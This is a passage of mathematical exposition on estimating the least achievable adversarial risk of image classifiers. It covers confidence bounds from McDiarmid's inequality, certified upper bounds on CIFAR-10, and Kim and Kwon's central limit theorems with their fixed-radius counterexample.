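A positive sample limit is more informative, because it gives a lower confidence bound on the population limit. Replacing one of $m$ independent inputs changes the sample limit by at most $1/m$. By McDiarmid's inequality, the sample limit exceeds its expected value by more than $\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/2m}$ with probability at most $\delta$. Since the expected value is no higher than the population limit, the latter is at least

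$$\inf_h\hat R(h)-\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2m}}$$

with confidence $1-\delta$. For the roughly 18,800 training images of the digits 1, 4 and 7, the margin at 95% confidence is 0.9 percentage points. If the images are independent draws, the population limit at radius 3 is therefore at least about 10.1%.

The sample limit gives no similar upper bound on the population limit, since it can be 0 when the population limit is 1/2. A certified classifier can give an upper bound, because the least risk cannot exceed the risk of any one classifier. For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the standard certified network described earlier puts the least risk at no more than about 65%. The leading classifier's measured error of 26.29% does not lower this bound, because attacks may have missed some of its errors.

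In 2026, Kim and Kwon proved central limit theorems for the least adversarial risk. Such theorems describe how an estimate's error is distributed in large samples, so they can provide two-sided confidence intervals. But Kim and Kwon's theorems do not cover an attacker with a fixed radius, because they require a penalty on the attacker's moves that varies continuously with the distance moved, is strictly convex, and grows faster than the distance, such as $(d/\varepsilon)^2$.

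An example by Kim and Kwon shows why a fixed radius causes difficulties. Three equally likely inputs, each with a different label, lie at $(0,1)$, $(1,0)$ and $(-1,0)$. Distance is the sum of the horizontal and vertical differences, and each input has a ball of radius $\varepsilon=1$ around it. All three balls contain the origin, so the least risk is 2/3. If the input at $(-1,0)$ moves left by any amount, its ball no longer touches the others and the least risk falls to 1/3.

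For the smoother costs, one theorem shows that the sample limit is approximately normally distributed around its own expected value. This describes how much the limit varies between samples but does not correct the downward bias, so it does not give a confidence interval for the population limit.

Their other theorem shows that adding random noise with a smooth distribution to the inputs removes this problem. The estimate is then approximately normal around the population limit for the noisy inputs, so estimating the variance gives a confidence interval for that limit, though not for the limit on the original inputs.

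Both theorems require a unique solution to the dual problem, which assigns a value to each input. For two classes, Kim and Kwon prove uniqueness if both classes have densities on connected regions and the attacker's optimal strategy leaves some inputs unpaired with the other class. They assume uniqueness for three or more classes.

They also bound how much worse than optimal the classifier that does best on a sample can be on new data. In $d\ge3$ dimensions, the bound on the expected excess shrinks as $n^{-1/d}$, where $n$ is the sample size. Halving this bound for general data with 3,072 features would take $2^{3072}$ times as many inputs, or roughly a billion times as many if the data effectively had only 30 dimensions.
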